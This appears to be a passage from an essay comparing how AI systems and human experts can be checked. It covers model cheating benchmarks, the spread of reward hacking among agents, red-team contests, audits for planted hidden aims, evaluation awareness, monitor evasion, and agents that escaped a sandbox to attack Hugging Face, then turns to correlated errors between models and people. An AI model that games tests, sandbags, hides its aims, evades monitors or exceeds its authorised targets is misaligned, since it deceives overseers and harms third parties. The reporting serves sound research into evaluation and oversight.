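| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Few professions, if any, seem to have been tested this way. Fingerprint examiners have taken accuracy tests, and insurers have compared their underwriters, but nobody has put named lawyers or doctors through the same 25 temptations and published how often each gave in. A professional body that tried would probably lose its members. The results for AI models are also useful to buyers because the models differ so much.

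Smaller differences between models are less informative. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. Repeating a scenario improves the estimate for that scenario but gives no information about others. By the same reasoning as before, even a model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios could cheat in about 11% of other scenarios of the same kind.

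The scores are also a poor guide to other faults. Google's newest Gemini models did better than most in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. A patient can learn from the tracker which companies' agents tend to cut corners, but none of these scores measures how often a chatbot gets a diagnosis wrong.

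Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private tests to AI developers. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, published by Gray Swan, advertises this service to some of the same kinds of companies that the tracker ranks. This is a conflict of interest similar to that of accountants who audit their own clients, though it doesn't prove that the results are wrong. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't rerun the tests and have to take some of the tracker's results on trust.

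Testing each agent alone can also miss how agents behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. Agents could see a record of their teammates' work. Among those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

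Social scientists who want to know how misconduct spreads through a workplace can't hire 20,000 people and randomly show some of them a colleague's fraud. Vaid did the equivalent with AI agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is a problem for anyone who relies on catching cheats one at a time.

### What attackers find

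Red-teamers look for whatever makes a system fail, so they don't need a representative sample of questions. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a month-long public contest it ran with AISI made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. A contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts in 12 days and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Only about a quarter of them succeeded even once.

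Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and reuse what works. Still, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying for free.

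In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) argues that fixed tests create a false sense of security because they use known attacks that don't adapt to the model's defences. By then, attackers in Gray Swan's public contests had broken all 50 agents tested, which came from 10 companies. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so a company that discovers an attack can warn the others.

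A successful attack proves that a fault exists but doesn't show how often a patient would run into it, since she isn't trying to trick the chatbot. The attacks matter to her mostly when someone else tricks it, for example by planting false instructions on a health website that the chatbot consults. People can be deceived too, and many employers send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks, though no employer could send them 5.7 million. A model's makers can also repeat a successful attack on the repaired version, whereas an employee who has fallen for one fake email will be on guard against the next.

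### Searching for a hidden aim

A model could also have an aim that its answers don't reveal. It might favour its maker's products and deny this when asked. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such an aim. They trained a model to exploit weaknesses in how it was graded and to conceal this, then gave it to four teams without telling them its aim. Three of the teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

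Contests like this are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the secret can't look for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start each search without knowing the secret. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of an open-weight model. One copy secretly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invented citations about AI safety, and another agreed with users even when they were wrong. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the copies not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

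The investigator, a small Anthropic model from 2025, questioned each copy and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A second model judged whether any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation.

The researchers also gave the investigator tools that exist only for AI. Some read the suspect model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, for example, separates that activity into features that people can try to label, such as "regulation" or "computer code". An activation oracle is another model that describes the activity in words. Others change how the investigator questions the model. The most successful tool had a helper model write the openings of many different texts for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

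Tools for reading the models' internals helped less. On the copies that were easiest to audit, they raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On copies that had received the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. Trying to push the models' internal activity towards honesty lowered the overall success rate the most, to 22.3%, because the models often gave false confessions that misled the investigator.

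Sometimes a tool found evidence that the investigator failed to use. One copy cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder picked out features about the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that noticing evidence is easier than thinking of the right explanation for it. This difficulty is also familiar in medicine.

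An audit can have systematic blind spots of its own, and running it again won't remove them. If every attempt independently had the average 35.5% chance of success, five attempts would find the planted behaviour 89% of the time. But the investigator found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, and the habit of agreeing with users in only 17 of 64.

These results may understate what auditors can do now, because the investigator was a weak model by the standards of late 2026 and human experts could have used the tools more skilfully. But the test was also easier than a real audit, because the investigator knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may leave clearer traces than faults that arise gradually in training. An auditor who finds nothing in a commercial model can't tell whether the model is sound or the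 search was too weak. Being able to look inside a model with tools such as autoencoders is currently a smaller advantage over checking human experts than it sounds, because careful questioning worked better for most of these models.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". If this awareness changes the model's behaviour, its test answers no longer represent its everyday ones, and a larger sample won't correct the difference. Thirty thousand error-free answers would then put an upper limit only on how often the model errs when it thinks it is being tested.

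OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, describes more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. It scored much the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that a model's makers don't want. Discussing these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone don't show that OpenAI is losing ground, but his argument is a reason to be less reassured by them.

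Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the results depend on the test used. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement in which OpenAI called it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

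AISI's result was much less comforting. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI simulated cybersecurity tests with some of the model's safeguards switched off, to see what it would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software that the target relies on.

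The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tests set different tasks under different conditions. But a reader who had seen only one of them would have misjudged the model. Evaluation awareness might also have affected the results, since a model that suspects a test might behave especially well, or might behave worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In AISI's test, another AI model simulated the environment, and no real attack took place.

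People behave differently under inspection too. Drivers, for example, slow down when they see a police car. Researchers deal with this by hiding the test, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with their résumés. Testers can disguise an AI test much more easily, for example by basing it on real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating the use of its coding tool inside the company.

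An employer who receives one convincing fake résumé is unlikely to realize it's a test, but a model may have read a great deal about how researchers test models, so disguising the test may get harder with each new version. Doctors are also easier to check because they can't keep up a performance for thirty years in front of colleagues, nurses and patients, while many of a model's conversations have no such witnesses.

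Evaluation awareness matters less for factual questions than for conduct. Noticing a test won't help a model diagnose asthma correctly unless it normally makes less effort. But the model could do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors who could only question models from outside failed to identify the sandbagging models.

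### Who may look

Anyone can question a public chatbot, but the company decides whether outsiders may see its weights, training data or unreleased versions. AISI could test GPT-6 Astra early and without all its safeguards only because OpenAI allowed it. Even the makers of open-weight models often don't release their training data. Auditors may need other records even more, such as the medical records that exposed the bias in the health-care algorithm.

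A government can require access that a company would rather not give. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but isn't publishing it. Officials may learn a lot from such evaluations, but the public can't judge how strict the tests are without seeing them.

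Some audits certify a company without examining much. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are. It cites, for example, an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google during the same period, including in cases that suggested it had broken wiretapping laws. Assessments of this kind measure a company against its own goals, so it can pass by setting easy ones.

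A thorough audit may still change little. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned an outside audit of its civil rights record, led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, with Megan Cacace, a partner at the firm Relman Colfax. The 89-page final report, published in 2020, harshly criticised the company for leaving up certain posts by President Trump and for choices that exposed the coming election to interference. Facebook promised to adopt more of the proposals but said it wouldn't make every change, and nobody could force it to. The report also covered only the United States. The German Marshall Fund acknowledges that this audit wasn't specifically about algorithms, but the same thing could happen to an audit of a chatbot.

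The German Marshall Fund wants audits to specify who examines the system, what access they have, which parts they examine, why, and by what standard. Without a shared standard, two companies can both advertise a successful audit when one auditor read a policy document and the other tested the model on 30,000 cases. Human professions have had longer to settle such matters, so a hospital that hires a doctor doesn't usually need to ask what a medical licence covers. But many licences certify training completed decades ago and don't reflect any mistakes the doctor has made since.

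### Answers that nobody else sees

When an expert makes a false claim in a journal or newspaper, other experts can read it and object, but if a chatbot makes the same claim to one patient, probably nobody else will see it. The chatbot could give a thousand patients each a slightly different version, and no specialist would see one unless a patient shared it.

A doctor's consultation is also private, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. But the doctor leaves notes that the next doctor can read, and a pharmacist may query her prescription. The chatbot's company can usually check more than this, at least for the conversations it keeps. It can search millions of them for a particular mistake, which no medical authority could do with consultations. It could also have doctors grade a random sample of the chatbot's answers, which would be far more representative than answers to a tester's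 invented questions. Outsiders normally can't do either, and privacy is a good reason not to give them everyone's medical conversations.

Tailored answers make outside testing harder still. Marchal and colleagues expect AI systems to store users' histories and preferences over long periods and continually adapt to them. Two patients who ask the same question about a cough may then get different answers, and a tester with a new account may get a third. To reproduce one patient's answer, the tester would need her history as well as her question.

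One of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built gave only positive feedback to people who appeared to be Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through ordinary conversation. With a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model, because many of the imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic. A tester who doesn't know which users to imitate could ask thousands of questions and never see the behaviour.

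Marchal and colleagues also worry that people will stop reviewing AI systems' work critically as the systems produce more of our knowledge. Private answers could speed this up, since experts can't argue with claims they never see. Some patients already help a little by showing a chatbot's advice to their doctor. But they are most likely to do so when the advice seems odd, and a plausible mistake would give them no reason to check.

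## Whether human experts or AI systems share more errors

A doctor who reviews a chatbot's advice to a patient won't catch a mistake that the doctor would also make. The argument that AI systems are easier to check than human experts assumes that experts are poor checks on one another because they share so much training. Researchers have begun to measure whether different AI models are better checks on one another, and most of their results suggest that they are worse.

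### How much a second opinion is worth

In the earlier asthma example, a second diagnosis raised the probability of asthma from 80% to 94% if the doctors judged independently, but left it at 80% if the second doctor repeated the first. Most second opinions fall in between. Statisticians measure how much two sources' errors overlap with a correlation, r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same cases. If r is 0.5, the second diagnosis raises the probability to about 86%.

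The same idea works for larger groups. Suppose that n checkers make errors of similar size, and that r is the correlation between any two checkers' errors. Together they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent checkers. To see why, let v be the variance of one checker's errors, which measures how widely they spread. Averaging m independent answers cuts the variance to v/m. Averaging n correlated answers cuts it only to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because each checker's error partly moves with the errors of the n − 1 others. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes it from a 1965 book on surveys by the statistician Leslie Kish.

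If the correlation r between checkers' errors is 0.1, 100 checkers are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and if r is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 2. Even a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice, reduces 100 checkers to the equivalent of about 50. Adding more checkers soon helps very little, because a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent checkers.

Researchers need reference answers to calculate r. If everyone in a field, including whoever wrote those answers, believes the same falsehood, it counts as correct. So r can be low even when a whole profession shares a mistake.

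### What human experts get wrong together

Economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found that in the 1990s, private economists' average forecasts predicted only two of 60 recessions a year ahead. Economists use much the same data and can read one another's forecasts. An economist who is alone in wrongly predicting a recession also risks more embarrassment than one who misses a recession along with everyone else. National statistics offices published figures showing that output had fallen, so nobody had to win an argument to correct these forecasts.

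The fingerprint examiners described earlier shared errors to a lesser degree. They missed 9% of matches overall and 19% of those a colleague had already missed, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.11. At that correlation, 100 examiners would be worth about eight independent ones. The researchers found the errors only because they already knew which prints matched.

Second opinions in medicine help a good deal, but less than they would if doctors erred independently. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) analysed physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases on an online training platform. The doctors who submitted the cases supplied the correct diagnoses, and a panel of licensed editors checked them. A single physician's list omitted the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and a combined list from five physicians omitted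 it in 22%. If their misses had been independent, all five would have missed the diagnosis only 3% of the time. Shared error doesn't explain the whole gap, because the combined list had room for only five diagnoses and could leave out a correct one that a doctor had suggested.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports that in 17 of 40 cases, most senior physicians and most of their less experienced colleagues were wrong. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 13 of those 17. With the model's help, the number of cases that most doctors in both groups got wrong fell to seven.

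For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and stomach acid. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomachs of most of their ulcer patients. Many specialists doubted that bacteria could cause ulcers. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, and his stomach became inflamed. He then ran a trial with 100 patients, in which ulcers returned within a year in 84% of those who still had the infection and 21% of those who had cleared it.

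A patient in 1980 could have asked a hundred doctors about her ulcer without learning that it came from an infection. Doctors corrected the error with biopsies and a trial rather than by collecting more opinions. An AI model trained on the textbooks of the time would probably have blamed stress, as doctors did. Such errors also occur outside medicine. When a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments in 2015, only 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results.

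### What AI models get wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have agreed a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

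These rates overstate how unusual the models are. Exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers, so human candidates would also agree on them more often than by chance. The reference answer may also sometimes be wrong and the models right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested missed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and a few of those questions may have had faulty answer keys.

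Better models make more similar mistakes, and this finding is harder to explain away. Kim and colleagues found it even after controlling for shared developers and designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more capable groups, even after accounting for the overlap their accuracy would produce by chance. Harder questions explained little of this increase.

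Shared errors are a particular problem when testers have one model grade another, as they often do. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake correct. Goel and colleagues give the example of a large Qwen model that approved 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of those from a more accurate Llama model. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid but unexpected answers to riddles, compared with about 5% of the expected ones. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so adding another judge would have corrected few of those rejections.

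Kohli had nine AI models from seven companies each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Equally accurate independent judges would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

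Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a larger panel of 32 models on similar tasks and found that it was still worth only about two independent votes. Some of the overlap comes from ambiguous sentences in the questions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree most about how to label the texts that people also disagree about. But ambiguity can't be the main reason for the overlap in Kohli's test, because the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes on the questions where at least 80% of people had agreed.

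AI models also share errors on legal and numerical questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from such models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones.

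### Why models resemble one another

Companies train their models on many of the same web pages, books and articles, so a mistake that appears often enough in this material can end up in all of the models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that models inherit mistakes from people, using questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models leaned too far towards "yes" or "no" on much the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT came out. The correlation was 0.87, but it covered only five topics and could be due to chance. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) also found that models made similar reasoning errors to one another and to people.

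Developers also use similar methods. Nearly all start from the same basic design, train the model to predict the next word, then adjust it with overlapping kinds of feedback, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) describes. If human raters everywhere prefer confident, balanced answers, models from different companies may all learn to give them. Companies competing for the same customers also have a reason to copy whatever makes a rival's model popular.

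Some developers train their models on text that other models wrote. They may do this deliberately, to avoid paying human experts, or by accident, because so much text on the web now comes from chatbots. An error in one company's model can then pass into another's.

Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributes, partly because companies keep their training data secret. Whether two models come from the same company seems to matter little. In Kohli's test, models from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs were all from different companies. A patient who checks one company's chatbot against another's is therefore getting a less independent opinion than they might expect from two different brands.

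AI models also give similar answers to questions that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. The researchers suggest that shared data or training on other models' text might explain this, but they couldn't confirm either.

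Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because any two answers to the same request will look somewhat alike. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. They also point out that nobody had given the same requests to people. But their criticism doesn't account for all of the effect, and their own results also showed little diversity, with 80.5% of the models' metaphors comparing time to a river.

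In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to seven models from different companies and to 102 people. In one test, participants had to think of unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork. The models' ideas were individually about as original as the people's, but they differed much less from one another. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, the average difference was 0.46 between two models and 0.74 between two people.

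A metaphor or a new use for a fork can't be wrong, so these studies measure shared habits rather than shared errors. Shared habits still matter for checking because a critic has to think of a possibility before testing it. For example, a doctor who asks three chatbots what else could explain a cough may get nearly the same list from each.

### People and models on the same questions

The fairest test would be to give experts and models the same questions, establish the right answers independently of both, and compare how often members of each group get the same questions wrong. Several published studies have done part of this, but none seems to have done all of it with current models.

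Kohli's comes closest. Each of his questions already had answers from 100 people, and he estimated that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of questions. The nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. Under the formula, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for models.

The comparison favours people in two ways. First, Kohli drew answers at random from the pool for each question instead of following the same ten people throughout, which hides any tendency for the same two people to make the same mistakes. Second, he defined the correct answer as whatever most people had said, so an error that most people share counts as right, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. The people also weren't experts, and judging pairs of sentences isn't much like diagnosing a cough.

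*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three models on classifying what had gone wrong in conversations between maths tutors and pupils. It compared their answers with reference answers that human raters had settled by discussing their disagreements. The models agreed with one another more than the two human raters had before their discussion. But the models' combined answers matched the reference answers no better than the best single model's did, and their errors leaned in the same direction. Judging the models by their agreement alone would therefore have overstated their reliability. The study had only two human raters, though, and they had helped to set the reference answers.

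In medicine, Zöller and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another more than with physicians, and that the difference was greatest when both were wrong. They did not compare physicians with one another. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. If Goel and colleagues are right about the trend, the remaining mistakes may overlap even more.

| Who answered | Task | Correlation between errors | Most independent checkers any number could be worth |
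|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint examiners | Recognising true matches | About 0.11 | 9 |
| Members of the public (Kohli) | Comparing sentences | About 0.08 to 0.16 | 6 to 12 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | Comparing the same sentences | 0.33 to 0.39 | About 3 |
| 15 small models | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Three models (Spiro) | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.3 |

Only the second and third rows come from the same questions, and the figures for fingerprint examiners and the public are rough calculations from published results. The forecasting figure can reflect more than shared mistakes, because Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and what happened. If two excellent forecasters both give an unpredictable event a 50% chance, both are off by the same amount in the same direction, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation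 between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but those people answered different questions.

Still, studies with quite different tasks and methods all find that errors are more correlated among models than among experts. On routine questions, then, experts seem to be more independent than AI models. The evidence is much weaker for errors that a whole profession shares, because a study that takes its correct answers from the profession can't detect them. Models trained on the profession's writing may be no better at avoiding those errors, though in the rare-disease study a model was right in most of the cases that both groups of doctors missed.

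### Making models differ while people grow more alike

Supporters of AI can reply that developers could deliberately make models differ, whereas nobody can retrain half of the world's doctors. Rival parties could each train their own model, as Shulman proposes, or a developer could leave certain textbooks out of one model's training data. Li and colleagues showed that even choosing carefully among existing models helps. Replacing at most two models in panels of the five or seven most accurate raised the panels' effective diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved their accuracy. The replacements were individually less accurate, but the models they replaced had mostly duplicated other panel members' answers.

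Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions also reliably made models' answers more varied. Wenger and Kenett told models to be as original and bold as possible, and promised them $200 for the highest score. The average difference between the models' ideas rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 between people's ideas.

More varied answers aren't necessarily better. Li and colleagues constructed an example in which a panel becomes more diverse and its average answer becomes less accurate. Making a model worse is an easy way to make it disagree with the others. A checker needs a model that is right where the others are wrong, and finding one requires reference answers. Kohli calculates that even if the correlation among his nine models were halved, they would be equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges, up from 2.2.

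People's independence isn't fixed either, and AI may be reducing it. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who got help from GPT-4 produced more creative stories than those who worked alone, but the stories written with help were also more alike. Since the help improved each writer's own work, none had a reason to refuse it. Other studies that Wenger and Kenett review found similar effects on essays and research ideas.

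Something similar may be happening in science. Heidari and Mohseni cite research which finds that AI increases scientists' output while narrowing the range of topics they study. Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers and estimated that AI shrinks the range of topics by about 5%. This is probably because AI tools work best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards established questions. The effect is small, and much of the work predates chatbots. But Marshall and Warren found the cause of ulcers by studying something that most specialists thought was settled, and a field with fewer people working on neglected questions will make fewer discoveries like theirs.

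The evidence on whether AI is already making experts' judgements more alike is mixed. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the eventual outcomes, but Spiro detected no additional movement towards the models' answers. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, and its second measurement came just a few months after the launch. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they may be less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

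Doctors and models currently check each other well because they make different mistakes. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a single physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases and a group of five in 55% to 65%. Adding even the weakest model to a group of physicians generally improved the result slightly. But those physicians made their diagnoses without seeing the models' answers. Suppose 100 doctors start consulting the same chatbot first, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.1 to 0.3. They would then be equivalent to about three independent doctors instead of nine. Each of them might well make fewer mistakes, as the doctors in the rare-disease study did, and many patients would accept that trade. But if the chatbot got a patient's diagnosis wrong, a second doctor would be more likely to make the same mistake.

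## Which checks work without human experts

Suppose every doctor and every chatbot tells a patient that her cough will clear up within two weeks. If they are all wrong, she will find out without an expert's help. To learn whether she has pneumonia, she needs a chest scan and a radiologist to read it. A scan can't show which of two treatments is better for her, so she has to rely on a specialist's judgement for that.

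People who test AI systems are in the same position. They may learn that an answer is wrong from a program or a public event, from a standard that experts have supplied, or from an expert who judges each answer.

| What experts must do | Examples | What shows that an answer is wrong | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, once someone has set up the check | Regenerating a cryptographic seed, scoring a forecast, running a proof checker | A program's output or a public event | The check may settle a different question from the one people care about |
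| Supply the standard | Predicting protein shapes, reading mammograms, answering exam questions, stating a theorem formally | Laboratory measurements, later diagnoses, an answer key or an agreed definition | The standard may be wrong |
| Judge every answer | Choosing a treatment, weighing a finely balanced appeal, deciding who deserves credit for a discovery | Specialists' opinions | Outsiders may be unable to tell who the real specialists are |

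### A number that anyone can regenerate

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal version of its model Claude had solved an old puzzle in cryptography in under half an hour. Many websites and devices prove their identity with digital signatures based on elliptic curves, which are equations with carefully chosen coefficients. The United States adopted a set of these curves as a standard in 2000. One coefficient of each curve comes from a 20-byte number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where it got them. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found curves that it alone could break.

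According to the usual story, Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds from a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the exact words. The story was wrong. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes how the NSA really made them. Anyone who can write a short program can repeat the process for the curve called P-256:

1. Start drand48, a standard random number generator, with the number 871696354. This is how a computer clock counted the seconds at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.
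2. Draw numbers from the generator one byte at a time and divide them into groups of 20 bytes.
3. Compare the 1,842nd group with the seed printed in the standard. They are the same.

The chance of hitting a particular seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶. A 20-byte number has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, and someone who tried every second of 1997 and 1998, with the first 10,000 groups for each, would see only about 6 × 10¹¹ of them.

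Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. Anyone can compare the seeds without knowing about elliptic curves, so nobody has to trust him, Anthropic, Claude or the NSA. The check works even if nobody can follow how Claude found the answer. The best human evidence had been a recollection, which nobody could check this way.

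The check settles where the seeds came from, but people mostly wanted to know whether the curves are safe. Valsorda argues that they are, because even if the NSA had been free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had only about a billion options. The most worrying method of rigging a curve that cryptographers had described relied on about 10²¹. A reader who can't assess that figure has to rely on cryptographers for it, and most of them already trusted the curves because 25 years of attacks had found no weakness. The procedure also produces other valid seeds, about as many as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped them.

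### Letting events decide

Forecasts don't need an expert to grade them if anyone can see what happened. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* separately compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring but had been 20 points a year before that.

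To compare two forecasts, Metaculus looks at the probability each gave to what actually happened. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between them. If the professionals gave an event 80% and the AI systems gave it 70%, and the event happened, the professionals lead by

100 × ln(0.80 / 0.70) ≈ 13 points.

A lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the AI systems gave it. With a lead of 0.26 points, the ratio is 1.003.

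Forecasting is about as close as anyone has come to a fair contest between experts and AI. Neither side writes the answers or can copy them, because they don't exist yet. A mistake that everyone shares doesn't show up in a comparison of the two sides' scores, but it does show up when the forecasts are checked against what happened. If all 20 forecasters expect a minister to survive a scandal and the minister resigns, anyone can see that all 20 leaned the wrong way.

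Checking a forecaster's accuracy takes many questions, though, because a single event can't refute a forecast of 70%. Somebody also has to word each question so that the outcome is clear. "Will the minister resign by 31 August?" is easy to settle, but "Will the economy shrink this quarter?" depends on government statisticians, who are experts. Questions that close within months also don't test forecasts about the next thirty years, so nobody can yet tell whether the systems that matched professionals on the summer's news would do as well on those.

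### Measuring proteins and waiting for cancers

AlphaFold2 earned its reputation for predicting protein shapes in CASP, a contest researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams receive only the sequence of building blocks in each protein and submit a predicted shape. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing which team made each prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

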